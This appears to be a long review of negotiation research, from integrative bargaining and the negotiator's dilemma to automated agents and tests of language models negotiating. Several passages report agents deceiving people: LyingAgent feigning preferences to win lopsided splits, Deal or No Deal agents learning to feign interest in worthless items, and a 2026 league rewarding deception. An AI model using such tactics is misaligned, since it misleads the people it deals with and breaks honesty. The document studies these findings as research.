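If the candidate starts with the Boston package, the company will refuse, because the package is worth less to it than its fallback of 35 points. By keeping the same target total and changing the terms, rather than settling for less, the candidate will reach 1 June and Denver in at most four proposals. That package is worth twice as much to the company as the next best. The candidate has to be flexible about the terms, because insisting on $100,000, 1 August and Denver would leave the company with only 20 points and no reason to sign.

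Trial and error is slower in New Recruit, where thousands of packages can give the candidate roughly the same total. Negotiators there need some idea of the other side's priorities to know which packages to try.

### Iron, coal and sulfur

In 1975, Pruitt and Lewis used their exercise on the prices of iron, coal and sulfur to test what happens when people can't just split every issue evenly. An even split gives each side $2,000, while trading iron for coal gives each $2,600. In one condition of their second experiment, each person had to earn at least $2,300, so a pair had to find at least half of the possible gains from trade to reach a deal.

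Chang and colleagues report that 67 percent of pairs reached a deal when both people scored high on cognitive complexity, roughly the tendency to consider a problem from several angles, compared with 46 percent when both scored low. That is 8 of 12 pairs against 6 of 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later research did find a similar pattern for cognitive ability, which made no difference in purely distributive bargaining but was markedly related to joint outcomes when people could trade between issues.

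A drawback of the requirement was that 11 of the 25 pairs failed to agree, although a deal worth $2,600 to each side was available. If a failure to agree counts as $0, the average joint payoff across all 25 pairs was at most $2,912. Every pair could have had a joint payoff of $4,000, or $2,000 each, by splitting every issue evenly. But if each person really had an alternative worth $2,300, they were right to refuse that split.

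Yang and Nyarko cite the same 1975 paper as evidence that exchanging information can raise joint gains and that purely distributive tactics tend to lower them.

### The negotiator's dilemma

Sharing information can make a trade possible, but it can also help the other side get a better deal at the sharer's expense. This is the *negotiator's dilemma*. In New Recruit, the bonus matters more to the candidate and vacation matters more to the recruiter. If both say so, they can exchange two steps of vacation for two steps of bonus, and each scores 1,200 points more than with the middle options.

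Now suppose that only the candidate is open about their priorities. The recruiter hides how few points it loses by raising the bonus, and offers to raise it by one step if the candidate accepts two steps less vacation. The candidate gains 200 points from this trade and the recruiter gains 1,600. If neither reveals their priorities, they may never find a trade.

| | Recruiter open | Recruiter guarded |
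|---|---|---|
| Candidate open | 1,200 and 1,200 | 200 and 1,600 |
| Candidate guarded | 1,600 and 200 | 0 and 0 |

A negotiator gains 400 points by being guarded when the other side is open, but gains 200 by being open when the other side is guarded, because a poor trade is better than none. Revealing one's priorities is therefore less risky than it sounds, at least for people who would otherwise have settled in the middle.

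Advice to "share information" should distinguish between priorities and fallbacks, because revealing a weak fallback is more dangerous. If a candidate admits that she has no other offer, the recruiter can hold out for a contract worth barely more than zero to her, when splitting every issue would have given her 2,400 points.

A negotiator who proposes a trade also has to be believed. In *The Manager as Negotiator*, Lax and Sebenius describe Les Winston, a metallurgist whose former employer, Ammetal, was suing him over a production process. Ammetal wanted half of his company's revenue for ten years, and Winston had offered 15 percent for five. He had also worked out a far cheaper process that would make the old one obsolete. He would have liked to develop it jointly with Ammetal, which was about to waste a lot of money on a plant for the old process.

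When Winston mentioned the discovery, an Ammetal executive thought he was bluffing. Winston couldn't prove it by showing Ammetal his work, because the company might steal it. A friend suggested that he offer Ammetal a 60 percent royalty on the old process, which was more than the company was asking for. Only someone who no longer needed the old process could afford to do this, so the offer would support his claim without revealing technical details.

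The friend's idea works because the same offer would ruin someone who was lying. Ordinary bargainers can rarely prove their honesty this way. In New Recruit, a candidate can show that vacation matters little to her by giving it up, but then she can no longer trade it for a higher bonus.

Trust can also help negotiators find trades. *Interpersonal Trust Within Negotiations* (Kong, Dirks and Ferrin, 2014) takes trust to mean the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects the other person to behave well. Individual studies had disagreed about whether trust helps. The paper pooled 38 of them and found considerable support for a model in which people who trust each other cooperate more, use fewer competitive tactics and reach higher joint payoffs. But Kong and colleagues found no study designed to test whether trust improves a negotiator's own result, which matters to someone deciding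 whether to be open.

### When one side has too much power

Honest negotiators can also miss joint gains because one of them has too little to win. Chang and colleagues show this in a theoretical model on the program of the American Economic Association's 2025 conference. Two parties with no secrets from each other first decide how much effort to put into investigating a possible improvement on the status quo, then divide any gain according to their bargaining power.

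In one example, from Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein, an oil company wanted to evict farmers from its land, and the conflict nearly became violent. A government official intervened and found that the farmers had already planted crops and needed the land soon, while the company would need it only after its exploratory work, so the two could use the land at different times.

In the model's version, eviction is worth 400 to the company and nothing to the farmers. Letting the farmers stay is worth 500 to the company and 100 to the farmers if the two uses don't interfere, and nothing to either if they do. The two possibilities are equally likely, so without further investigation, letting the farmers stay has an expected total value of 300, and eviction looks better.

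Finding out the truth would raise the expected total from 400 to 500, before costs. The farmers can expect at most 40 of the extra 100 if they have 40 percent of the bargaining power, and at most 20 if they have 20 percent, but investigating takes the same amount of their time either way. Chang and colleagues calculate that both sides would take part if the farmers had 40 percent, but that the farmers would refuse if they had 20 percent. With these numbers, the farmers need about 24 percent of the bargaining power for taking part to be worthwhile.

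A company with 80 percent of the power therefore gets 400, the same as it would have got from eviction. It would have done better with 60 percent. More power gives a party a larger share of any gains, but beyond some point the other side has no reason to look for them.

The stronger party could solve this by paying the weaker one to take part, as timeshare companies do when they offer free vacations to people who sit through a sales presentation. In the model, allowing such payments benefits both sides only when the imbalance is large. With a smaller imbalance, the stronger party already gets most of the gains and would pay more than it gained from a better investigation.

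Banning payments altogether can also help. The farmers then keep the whole 100 whenever farming turns out to be possible, however weak they are, so they have a reason to find out whether it is. But the parties will sometimes reject a good plan because the winner can't compensate the loser.

The result depends on the parties investigating first and dividing the gains later. In a real negotiation they often do both at once, and the weaker side may take part only because staying out would be worse for it. The model also leaves out the negotiator's dilemma, since nobody in it has private information to protect.

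### What raises joint payoffs

Considerate people find better trades, but only if they are also reluctant to give in. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000), in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation*, pooled 28 studies to compare two theories. Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition implies that caring about the other side's outcome should help in general. Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's dual concern theory implies that it should help only people who also resist yielding on their own interests.

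The evidence favored dual concern theory. Prosocial negotiators, who cared about both sides' outcomes, were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint payoffs than egoistic ones, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown.

The job offer suggests why. A considerate candidate with no firm target can make the company happy and end the negotiation by accepting $95,000 and 1 July. If the candidate won't go below 60 points, they have to keep looking for a package that the company will also like. An egoistic candidate with the same target has less reason to care what the company likes, and may just repeat the demand.

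It seems to make little difference whether people are considerate by nature or because the experimenters told them to be. But the results did depend on how the studies treated pairs that failed to agree. People who refuse to yield are presumably more likely to end up with no deal, as many of Pruitt and Lewis's pairs did, so a study that leaves pairs without a deal out of its averages will make stubbornness look better than it is.

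Cooperative pairs also make better use of what they tell each other. In videotaped negotiations among 176 undergraduates, cooperative pairs reached agreement by exchanging information, while individualistic pairs shared little. Pairs that exchanged more information understood each other more accurately, but only if they were cooperative. Perhaps individualistic negotiators don't believe what they hear, or don't tell the truth.

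Selfish people can still find good trades. *Social Motives in Negotiation* reports an experiment on a simulated job negotiation between prosocial pairs, "proself" pairs (people who put themselves first) and mixed pairs. All three types of pair reached high joint gains in broadly the same way, by sharing more information about priorities and arguing less, though each type also used its own strategies.

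Having at least one team in the negotiation also raised joint profit in experiments by Thompson and colleagues. Letting team members meet in private didn't increase this gain. Both the teams and the individuals facing them expected the team to do better, but the results didn't support this.

Negotiators can also make several offers at once, all worth the same to themselves, and let the other side choose. These are called *multiple equivalent simultaneous offers*, or MESOs. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations* suggests scoring each option in points, combining options into packages with about equal totals, and typically presenting three packages.

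The candidate in the job offer could present three of the four packages worth 60 points. If the company picks 1 June and Denver, the candidate has found the best trade without asking about the company's priorities. Presenting three packages chosen at random, instead of one, raises the chance of including the best one from one in four to three in four.

*Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with a single package offer in six experiments. Joint outcomes were higher with multiple offers because, as in the example, a set of offers was more likely to include a good starting point for the recipient. People who made multiple offers also did better for themselves, because recipients saw a choice as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement and stayed closer to the opening terms. Those who offered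 a choice also came across as more cooperative.

The offers still reveal something about the candidate's preferences. Suppose the company compares the package with $100,000 and 1 June to the one with $95,000 and 1 August, both in Denver. If it believes that the candidate values them equally, it can infer that two months' delay is worth only $5,000 to her. It could then ask for 1 June at a lower salary. But it learns this only after she has made a high demand, which is better for her than volunteering the information at the start.

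### Improving a deal after signing it

Raiffa's post-settlement settlement deals with the dilemma by having the third party look for a better deal only after the parties have signed one. Either party can choose to keep the signed deal.

Suppose the candidate and the company have signed the deal that splits everything, worth 40 points to the candidate and 60 to the company. Four other packages would benefit at least one of them without hurting the other. One gives the candidate 60 and the company 80, two give them 50 and 70, and one gives them 40 and 100. They could still argue over which to choose, since the company would prefer the last package and the candidate gains nothing from it. But the candidate can't end up with fewer than 40 points, so it is now much safer for the candidate to be honest about the starting date.

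Yang and Nyarko argue that much private information loses its value as leverage once the parties have fixed the price. A buyer's urgent deadline, for example, can raise the price of a web domain before the deal but not after it. They raise and answer the objection that bargaining again after a deal is just a second negotiation with better fallbacks, in which people will be as guarded as before.

Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang ran an experiment on suppliers bidding for a project. The suppliers knew which location the buyer would like best, and it was also the cheapest for them. If they recommended it before the auction, competition could pass the savings on to the buyer. Only 42 percent of bidders recommended it beforehand, but 94 percent of winning suppliers did afterwards. This is good evidence that timing affects disclosure, but both sides wanted the same location, and people might be more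 careful with information about a trade.

The Program on Negotiation's *MESO* (2010) adds that people may be more relaxed once a first agreement has shown that they can work together.

Earlier software based on Raiffa's idea had disappointing results. Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell built a system that asked each party for numerical preferences, scored their tentative deal and suggested better ones. In their 1997 test, 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached this stage, of which six reopened the deal and three improved it. In 2016, Johannes Gettinger and colleagues studied a larger sample of people who had bargained over bicycle parts on Inspire, a web-based negotiation system. Of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal, 52 entered the post-settlement phase and 21 reached a better deal.

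Most of the Inspire pairs never tried to improve their deal. Among those that did, 40 percent succeeded, compared with 13 percent overall. Reopening a deal meant negotiating with the same person again, and participants in the 1997 study said this brought back the discomfort of bargaining. The suggestions also relied on preferences that people had stated before the talks. Some people had since changed their minds, but Inspire didn't let them update their answers.

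Yang and Nyarko's experiment, run in January 2026 with 344 people, removed these obstacles. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In the pairs that got help, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each side for three minutes. It had access to the agreement and the chat but not the private instructions, so it had only the details about people's circumstances that they chose to share. The system then drafted a complete new agreement, which each person only had to accept or reject.

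Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs (87 percent), only one accepted in nine, and neither did in one. Comparing 87 percent with Inspire's 13 percent exaggerates the improvement, because every pair in the new study received a proposal, while the Inspire pairs had to choose to look for one. The earlier systems could also check a new deal against stated preferences, so an "improved" deal meant one with a higher score. Yang and Nyarko had no payoff tables, so they took acceptance as evidence that a proposal was better for at least one side and worse for neither.

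Satisfaction with the final agreement, the main measure, averaged 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 7 among people who had the interviews and 4.90 among those who didn't. The interview group also rated the agreement 0.71 points higher on fairness and the process 0.64 points higher on satisfaction. They found their agreements just as clear as the other group did, even though most now contained several more terms.

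Some of the difference between the groups may have little to do with the terms. The comparison group had no interview, so the difference could partly reflect the pleasure interviewed people took in being asked what they wanted. The instructions also told the interview group that the system was designed to find "win-win improvements", which might have encouraged people to see them. People in this group could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good agreement, "including price and other terms", so some may have accepted extra terms in the hope of a larger bonus.

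The proposals mostly left the price unchanged and added practical terms, such as payment dates, that any careful lawyer would have included. The gain may have come from filling gaps in a bare agreement rather than from finding trades between issues. Yang and Nyarko could test this by giving some pairs a standard set of terms without any interviews.

The interviews at least let people turn down unsuitable ideas. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more than any other topic, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a clear or mixed position wanted it. A standard contract couldn't have adjusted to such preferences.

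People who knew about the second stage might also have put less effort into the first, or saved their information for later. The interview group knew in advance that help was coming, but its pairs were no worse at adding terms other than price. Few pairs in either group added any, with such terms appearing in 12 of the interview group's 75 original agreements and 8 of the other group's 83.

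## Negotiating software before language models

Inspire's software helped people improve a deal they had already made. Other researchers wrote programs, called agents, that did the bargaining themselves. An agent works from the same kind of private payoff table that people get in a scored exercise. It adds up points without error, but its designer still has to decide which issues it should discuss together, how to work out what the other side wants, and when to concede.

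### Together, in parallel or in sequence

*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) analyzed the first of these decisions mathematically by comparing three procedures. In the package procedure, every offer covers all the issues, and the other side accepts or rejects the whole offer. In the parallel procedure, the agents divide the issues into groups and negotiate all the groups at once but independently. In the sequential procedure, they negotiate the groups one after another.

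In the model, each issue is a pie of size 1, and two agents take turns proposing how to divide the pies. The pies shrink by a constant factor each round, and if the agents haven't agreed by a fixed round, both get nothing. An agent's payoff is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by the weight it gives that issue. In the simplest version, both agents know all the weights.

The agents reason backward from the deadline. The agent that proposes in the last round can demand everything, because the other agent gets nothing by refusing. Suppose there are two rounds and the pies halve in between. The second agent could get all of every half-sized pie by waiting, so the first agent has to offer it something worth as much right away. The first agent chooses the offer that keeps the most value for itself. It divides its own weight on each issue by the other agent's and gives away the issues with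 the lowest ratios first.

Fatima and colleagues give an example with three issues, each a pie to be divided. The first agent weights them 1, 2 and 3, and the second agent weights them 1, ½ and ¼. Waiting would be worth 0.875 to the second agent, so in a package the first agent can offer it 0.875 of the first pie and keep everything else, which gives the first agent 5.125.

If the third issue is in a group of its own, the first agent has to give up half of that pie as well. That half is worth 1.5 to the first agent and only 0.125 to the second. The first agent ends up with 3.75 and the second still gets 0.875, so the result isn't Pareto-efficient. If all three issues are separate, the first agent gets only 3. The package procedure always produces an efficient result, because the proposer picks the package that is best for itself among those that give the other agent a fixed amount.

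The second agent gains nothing from the package in this example because the deadline is so short. With three rounds and the same weights, the agents get 5.25 and 0.75 with a package, and 4.5 and 0.4375 if they settle each issue separately. The second agent benefits because it would now propose in the second round, when it could concede things that matter little to it, so the first agent has to offer it more to reach agreement at once.

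The sequential procedure also prevents trades between groups and adds delay, because the agents can't settle the second group until the second round, when its pies have already shrunk. Fatima and colleagues found that the package procedure was also best for both agents when they were uncertain about each other's payoffs and when the value of one issue depended on another, though the calculations were harder.

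The candidate and the company had the same problem when they fixed the salary first. Long agendas are also less of a burden for software than for people. For fully informed agents, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of issues times the number of rounds. The model includes distributive and integrative issues but no compatible ones, because both agents always want more of every pie.

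### A competition for agents

Outside such models, agents rarely know each other's weights. Since 2010, the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has tested agents that lack this knowledge. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 competition, which 18 teams entered.

Two agents took turns proposing complete packages until one accepted or three minutes ran out. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, with 0 for failing to agree, and in some scenarios they fell as time passed. Each agent could assume that the other side's points added up across issues, but it had no information about how the other side ranked the options, even within a single issue. It couldn't carry anything it learned from one negotiation to the next.

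The teams designed the scenarios themselves, and the organizers rated each one by its *opposition*. On a graph with one party's payoff on each axis, both parties get everything they want at the point (1, 1). Opposition is the distance from that point to the nearest available package. It was 0.092 in a scenario about the features of a car, where both sides could get almost everything, and 0.840 in one called Nice or Die, which had only three outcomes. Both agents could get 0.3, or either one could get 1 and the other 0.16.

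If each side's payoffs in New Recruit were scaled from 0 for its worst package to 1 for its best, its opposition would be about 0.43. The competition's Energy scenario, which also had eight issues with five options each, had a similar opposition of 0.445.

Like the conflict strength coefficient, opposition doesn't distinguish trades from shared interests. Suppose two parties disagree on two issues, which one party weights 0.75 and 0.25 and the other weights 0.25 and 0.75. Each can get 0.75 by trading. Now suppose they weight both issues equally, but one issue is compatible. If they choose the outcome they both prefer on that issue and split the other, each again gets 0.75. Opposition is 0.35 in both cases, although only the first requires a trade.

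Some of the scenarios included shared interests. In one about a company takeover, both companies wanted the intellectual property, though it mattered much more to the buyer. Both also wanted the buyer to hire the founders of the acquired company. But the competition ranked agents by their own average payoff, so the ranking didn't show whether an agent was good at finding shared interests, was good at trading or just conceded little.

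Many agents, including the 2011 winner, HardHeaded, estimated the other side's preferences by counting how often each option appeared in its offers. If a company asks for 1 June in every offer but varies the salary, the date probably matters more to it. HardHeaded then compared packages worth about the same to itself and proposed the one it estimated was best for the other side. People do something similar when they hold their target steady and vary the terms, but a program can do it much faster.

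Counting also works for compatible issues. If the company keeps asking for Denver, the count suggests that it wants Denver, whatever the agent prefers. An agent that starts from these counts doesn't have the fixed-pie belief that most people bring to a negotiation. However, an opponent that repeats the same package reveals little about which parts matter most, and one that asks for things it doesn't want can mislead the agent. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) later rewarded agents for deceiving their opponents as well as for the deals they made.

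Gahboninho nearly won the 2011 final without estimating which packages the other side would like. It averaged 0.740, against 0.749 for HardHeaded, the winner. Gahboninho checked whether the opponent was conceding or adapting to it and, if so, gave up almost nothing. It chose its proposals at random from the packages that met its own target.

In six of the eight scenarios, the worst finalist earned at least 80 percent as much as the best. The finalists' earnings differed more in Nice or Die and Energy, the two scenarios with the highest opposition. The competition therefore distinguished agents mainly by how they handled conflict, and much less by how well they found joint gains.

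A later result raises more doubt about how much these scenarios tested an agent's understanding of its opponent. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes Dave de Jonge's work on MiCRO, a strategy that doesn't learn or model its opponent. MiCRO outperformed the strongest agents from four years of the competition by exploiting regularities in scenarios of this kind.

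### Agents against people

People negotiate more slowly than programs, which can exchange thousands of offers in the time a person takes to read a few. People also explain themselves, get annoyed and make offers on only some of the issues. Mell and Gratch's *Grumpy & Pinocchio* introduced IAGO, a web platform where a person and an agent can make such partial offers, send emoticons and use prepared sentences to say or ask which items matter more.

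In their sample task, the two sides divide five units each of gold, iron, bananas and spices. A unit of spices is worth 4 points to the person and 1 to the agent, a unit of bananas is worth 3 and 2, and the values are reversed for gold and iron. All four issues are integrative. If each side takes the two goods it values more, each gets 35 points.

ANAC added a human–agent league, run on IAGO, in 2017. Its task had four issues, with three, two, six and three items to divide. Both sides could earn the most from the six-item issue, so they competed for it. They had different preferences on the two three-item issues and could gain by trading them. None of the issues was compatible, so the two sides could not discover that they wanted the same outcome on any of them.

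Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018) report in *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* that LyingAgent scored highest that year. Its main designer was Zahra Nazari, a coauthor of the study in which a woman pretends to want oranges. LyingAgent used the same trick, and people thought they were getting a fair deal when the split was closer to 70–30.

An agent gains little from being liked in a one-off negotiation, so for the 2018 season the organizers had each person negotiate with the same agent three times, for seven minutes each. The tasks had the same structure as in 2017, and about 25 people faced each agent. Only the agent's total points counted for the prizes, because the organizers expected an unpleasant agent to do worse in later rounds. After each negotiation, people rated how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked the agent and whether they would negotiate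 with it again.

In *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff*, Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2019) report that an agent called Equalist won with an average of 89.7 points, compared with 72.8 for the organizers' baseline agent. Equalist offered people a very good deal in the first negotiation in return for one for itself in the second, then bargained hard in the third. It averaged 24.5, 36.1 and about 29 points in the three negotiations. This is logrolling between negotiations instead of between issues. People seem to have accepted that they owed the agent a favor without keeping close track of how large it was.

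Glinda was the most likeable agent, with a combined rating of 17.7 out of 21, against an average of 14.4. People gave lower ratings to agents that beat them by more, and higher ratings when the joint payoff was larger. The conflict between winning and being liked was clearest when the joint payoff was high. Perhaps people resent losing most of a gain they helped to create.

When the joint payoff was low, winning seemed to do less harm. Mell and colleagues say in their results that agents with a bigger lead were better liked in these cases, but in their discussion they say there was no correlation.

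The ratings probably exaggerate the conflict, because one of the three questions was about satisfaction with the agreement. Someone who got few points could rate that low without disliking the agent. The competition also didn't vary one behavior at a time, so it can't show whether people liked winning agents less because they won or because their tactics were unpleasant.

The league used IAGO until 2022. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions*, the 2026 league had a new interface in which agents could write freely to their human partners, and teams could base their agents on a language model.

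### Learning from human dialogue

The IAGO designers wrote their agents' strategies by hand. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues instead trained neural networks on 5,808 typed negotiations between people. Two players divided five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and every item was worth something to at least one of them. After ten turns, they could end the talks without a deal, in which case both scored zero.

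The first agent only learned to imitate the people in these dialogues. Its English was fluent, but it gave in too easily. The researchers tried two remedies. In one, the agent practiced against a copy of the imitator, and training reinforced the messages that led to higher scores. They kept the copy fixed because when both agents learned, their language stopped resembling English. The other was planning, which they called rollouts. Before each turn, the agent generated ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

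The researchers then tested the agents on people, whom they told that they were negotiating with other people.

| Agent | Talks ending in a deal | Agent's average, deals only | Agent's average, all talks | Person's average, all talks | Efficient deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 66.2% |
| Practice | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 69.1% |
| Planning | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 78.3% |
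| Practice and planning | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 82.4% |

The agent with both practice and planning did by far the best in the deals it completed, but it failed to reach a deal so often that its payoff over all talks was slightly lower than the imitator's. The average joint payoff also fell, from 10.5 to 8.8. The agent tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which had worked well against the imitator in training, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

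The agents also feigned interest in items they did not value. In one dialogue, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It began by asking for the hats and all four books, then "gave up" the books and got both hats. The agent scored 10 and the person 6. No other division had a higher joint payoff, but if the person had known that the books were worthless to the agent, they might have held out for a hat.

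Nobody programmed this tactic, and people in the training dialogues were generally honest. Lewis and colleagues say they found many cases, but they don't report how often the agents used it or how much they gained from it.

Most of the issues in this task are integrative, and some are one-sided, like the books in that dialogue. An item that both players value equally is distributive. There are no compatible issues, because each item goes to one player and neither player is ever better off without an item.

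Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) thought these dialogues were too close to a bare exchange of offers, partly because people have no particular reason to want a hat or a ball. For *CaSiNo*, they collected 1,030 dialogues between people playing campsite neighbors, who divided three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player was given a random order of priority for the three goods, and a package was worth 5 points for the highest priority, 4 for the second and 3 for the lowest. Before starting, players made up reasons for their priorities, such as needing extra water for a long hike.

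In one dialogue, the first player cared most about water and least about firewood, while the second cared most about food and least about water. The second player offered all the water in return for all the food. The first player wanted some food too, so they agreed that the first player would get three packages of water and one of food, and the second would get three of firewood and two of food. The first player scored 19 points and the second scored 22. Their joint payoff of 41 was one point below the maximum, because the package of food that went to the first player was worth 4 points to that player but 5 to the second.

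The largest possible joint payoff was 36 when the players had the same priorities, and 39 or 42 when their priorities differed. Actual joint payoffs rose with this maximum (r = 0.43), so people found at least some of the available trades. They had some help from a video, shown to everyone beforehand, that advised them to discuss their preferences.

Players also gained little by finding a good trade. Two players with identical priorities had 36 points to share, and even with the most favorable priorities, the best possible trade raised that total to only 42. If they walked away, each player got only 5 points, so almost any reasonable division was better than no deal. CaSiNo is therefore more useful for studying what people say when they bargain than for testing whether they can find a difficult agreement.

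Players with the same priorities faced three distributive issues, while those with different priorities had integrative issues to trade. As in *Deal or No Deal?*, there were no compatible issues. Every package was worth at least 3 points to both players, so each wanted it for themselves.

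## The first tests of language models on the three issue types

With language models, researchers no longer had to train an agent to negotiate before testing it. They could explain the game in ordinary English, add a payoff table and have two models negotiate. In January 2024, Davidson and colleagues did this with games that included a compatible issue, which neither *Deal or No Deal?* nor CaSiNo had.

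### A landlord and a tenant

In these games, one agent advises a landlord and the other advises a prospective tenant. The monthly rent, which runs from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $100, is distributive, because each step up moves one point from the tenant to the landlord. The number of days a year the tenant may sublet is also distributive. The length of the lease, from six months to three years, is compatible, because each step toward three years gives both sides a point. The researchers used one or two of these issues at a time, and in some two-issue games they gave the parties different weights for the issues.

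Each agent sees only its own payoff table. On its turn, it writes a private note that ends with an offer it would accept on each issue, then writes a message to the other side. The talks last at most ten rounds. A pair gets zero unless it settles both issues.

Playing the landlord or moving first might be an advantage, so each model took both roles and both starting positions, and the researchers averaged the results. They scaled payoffs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model got its favorite option on every issue. They reported one average for all games, counting failed games as zero, and another for completed deals only.

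### Models against copies of themselves

The first tests used *self-play*, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself. To qualify, a model had to reach at least one deal in ten attempts at a single distributive issue. Meta's Llama 2 models failed, partly because they did not keep to their assigned side. Six others passed: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's chat-bison, and Cohere's Command and Command Light. The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal, followed by the average payoff in those deals.

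| Model | One distributive issue | One compatible issue | One of each, equal weights | Two opposed issues, different weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75%, 0.50 | 58%, 0.99 | 44%, 0.72 | 5%, 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53%, 0.50 | 69%, 0.78 | 38%, 0.64 | 35%, 0.55 |
| Claude 2 | 88%, 0.50 | 75%, 0.61 | 56%, 0.57 | 68%, 0.53 |
| chat-bison | 35%, 0.50 | 46%, 0.92 | 25%, 0.65 | 19%, 0.52 |
| Command | 10%, 0.50 | 60%, 0.78 | 12%, 0.75 | 35%, 0.56 |
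| Command Light | 46%, 0.50 | 35%, 0.82 | 80%, 0.60 | 30%, 0.45 |
| Best possible payoff | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Depends on the weights |

When two copies divide a single distributive issue, their average payoff is always 0.5, so only the share of deals can differ.

On the compatible issue, GPT-4 nearly always settled on the lease length both sides liked best when it reached a deal, but it reached no deal in 42 percent of games. Claude 2 reached more deals, with an average payoff of 0.61 on this issue. Both sides get roughly that much from a two-year lease when both would prefer three years. Picking a length at random would have averaged 0.5.

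If failed talks count as zero, GPT-4 averaged 0.57 and Claude 2 averaged 0.46. Almost all of GPT-4's shortfall came from failed talks. Claude 2 lost slightly more from poor deals (0.29) than from failed talks (0.25).

With one issue of each kind and equal weights, any deal with a three-year lease gives the pair an average of 0.75, whatever they decide on the other issue. GPT-4's 0.72 is therefore close to the maximum, although it looks like a steep drop from 0.99. Claude 2's 0.57 again isn't far above what random choices would give.

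Adding a second issue reduced agreement rates for the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Command Light agreed more often with two issues than with one, although Davidson and colleagues write that the rates fell for all the models.

Only the game with two opposed issues tested whether the models could trade concessions on one issue for gains on the other. The researchers also tried different weights with one compatible and one distributive issue, but that left nothing to trade. An even split of two opposed issues gives each side 0.5, and completed deals averaged between 0.45 and 0.56, so the models seem to have found few good trades. The paper doesn't print the weights, so it is hard to say how much they missed. GPT-4 reached agreement in only 5 percent of these games, so its average of 0.52 probably comes from a single negotiation.

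A blog post from EPFL (2024), the Swiss university where most of the team worked, says that most models "take advantage of cooperative opportunities". This is too favorable, since the paper itself says that they "struggle to cooperate".

### Models against each other

The researchers then tried *cross-play*, in which two different models negotiate with each other. They left out Command Light because its self-play transcripts looked suspect.

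GPT-3.5 was the best at claiming value. On a single distributive issue, it averaged 0.61 in completed deals, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4. Across all the purely distributive games, it took 57 percent of the points in its deals with GPT-4 and 68 percent in its deals with Command. GPT-4 had the highest average on a single compatible issue, 0.87, a strength that a ranking based only on who won more points would have missed.

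Every model except Claude 2 reached deals more often with other models than with itself. GPT-4's overall rate rose from 28 percent in self-play to 42 percent with other models, while Claude 2's fell from 61 to 50 percent. Testing only in self-play would therefore have overstated how often Claude 2 reached agreement with other models and understated how often GPT-4 did.

Davidson and colleagues also thought strong models might teach weaker ones. Claude 2 kept its private notes within the word limit 8 percent of the time in self-play and 37 percent in cross-play, while GPT-4's rate fell from 100 to 78 percent. But a model has no access to the other side's notes, so it is hard to see how it could copy their length.

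A more likely explanation is that the cross-play figures average the two players in each game. Claude 2's four opponents had an average self-play rate of 70 percent, and Claude 2's own rate was 8 percent. The midpoint is 39 percent, close to the reported 37.

### Beliefs and deadlines

The researchers used the private notes to check whether agents acted on what they had written. If the landlord's agent listed $1,000 as an acceptable rent and then offered $800, they counted that as a break with its own position. They also asked agents what the other side would accept, and counted it as a break if the next offer was more generous than that. GPT-4 passed the two checks 91 and 92 percent of the time, and chat-bison 79 and 61 percent.

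These checks measure whether an agent's offers are consistent with its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are accurate. They therefore can't detect the incompatibility error, because an agent that wrongly believed the tenant wanted a short lease could offer one and pass. Comparing each agent's stated beliefs with the other side's payoff table would have measured the error directly.

GPT-4 also had trouble finishing negotiations. In early trials, two copies that were $100 apart on rent would make offers in between, such as $925 and $942, even though the published payoff table allows only multiples of $100. Showing the agents the round number raised GPT-4's agreement rate by almost 50 percent but made little difference to GPT-3.5's. The researchers had hesitated to show it because an agent that knows which round is last can try to exploit the final offer, but they included it in all the main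 tests. GPT-4's agreement rates in those tests were low even with this help.

### Few games and uncertain deals

Papers with Code's *LAMEN Transcripts* (2024), a listing of the study's data, lists 942 self-play negotiations. That is about 26 for each combination of model and game, though GPT-4 had only about 15 because it was expensive to run. GPT-4 agreed more often on a distributive issue (75 percent) than on a compatible one (58 percent), but each figure has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

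Some of the reported standard errors are also too small. Claude 2's rate of 88 percent on a distributive issue has a reported standard error of zero, but with 26 games it would ordinarily be about 6 percentage points.

The definition of a deal is a bigger problem. The researchers told agents to signal agreement with the phrase "We agree on all issues", but many did not, so the researchers counted a deal whenever the two agents' private notes listed the same acceptable options. Two agents can write down the same rent even though neither has accepted it from the other. If a deal also requires both agents to use the phrase, Claude 2's overall deal rate in self-play drops from 61 to 26 percent. GPT-3.5's drops only from 46 to 40 percent, so it then has the highest rate.

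GPT-3.5 may have had another advantage because the researchers did most of their tuning on it, including setting how much of the conversation agents could see and how long their notes could be.

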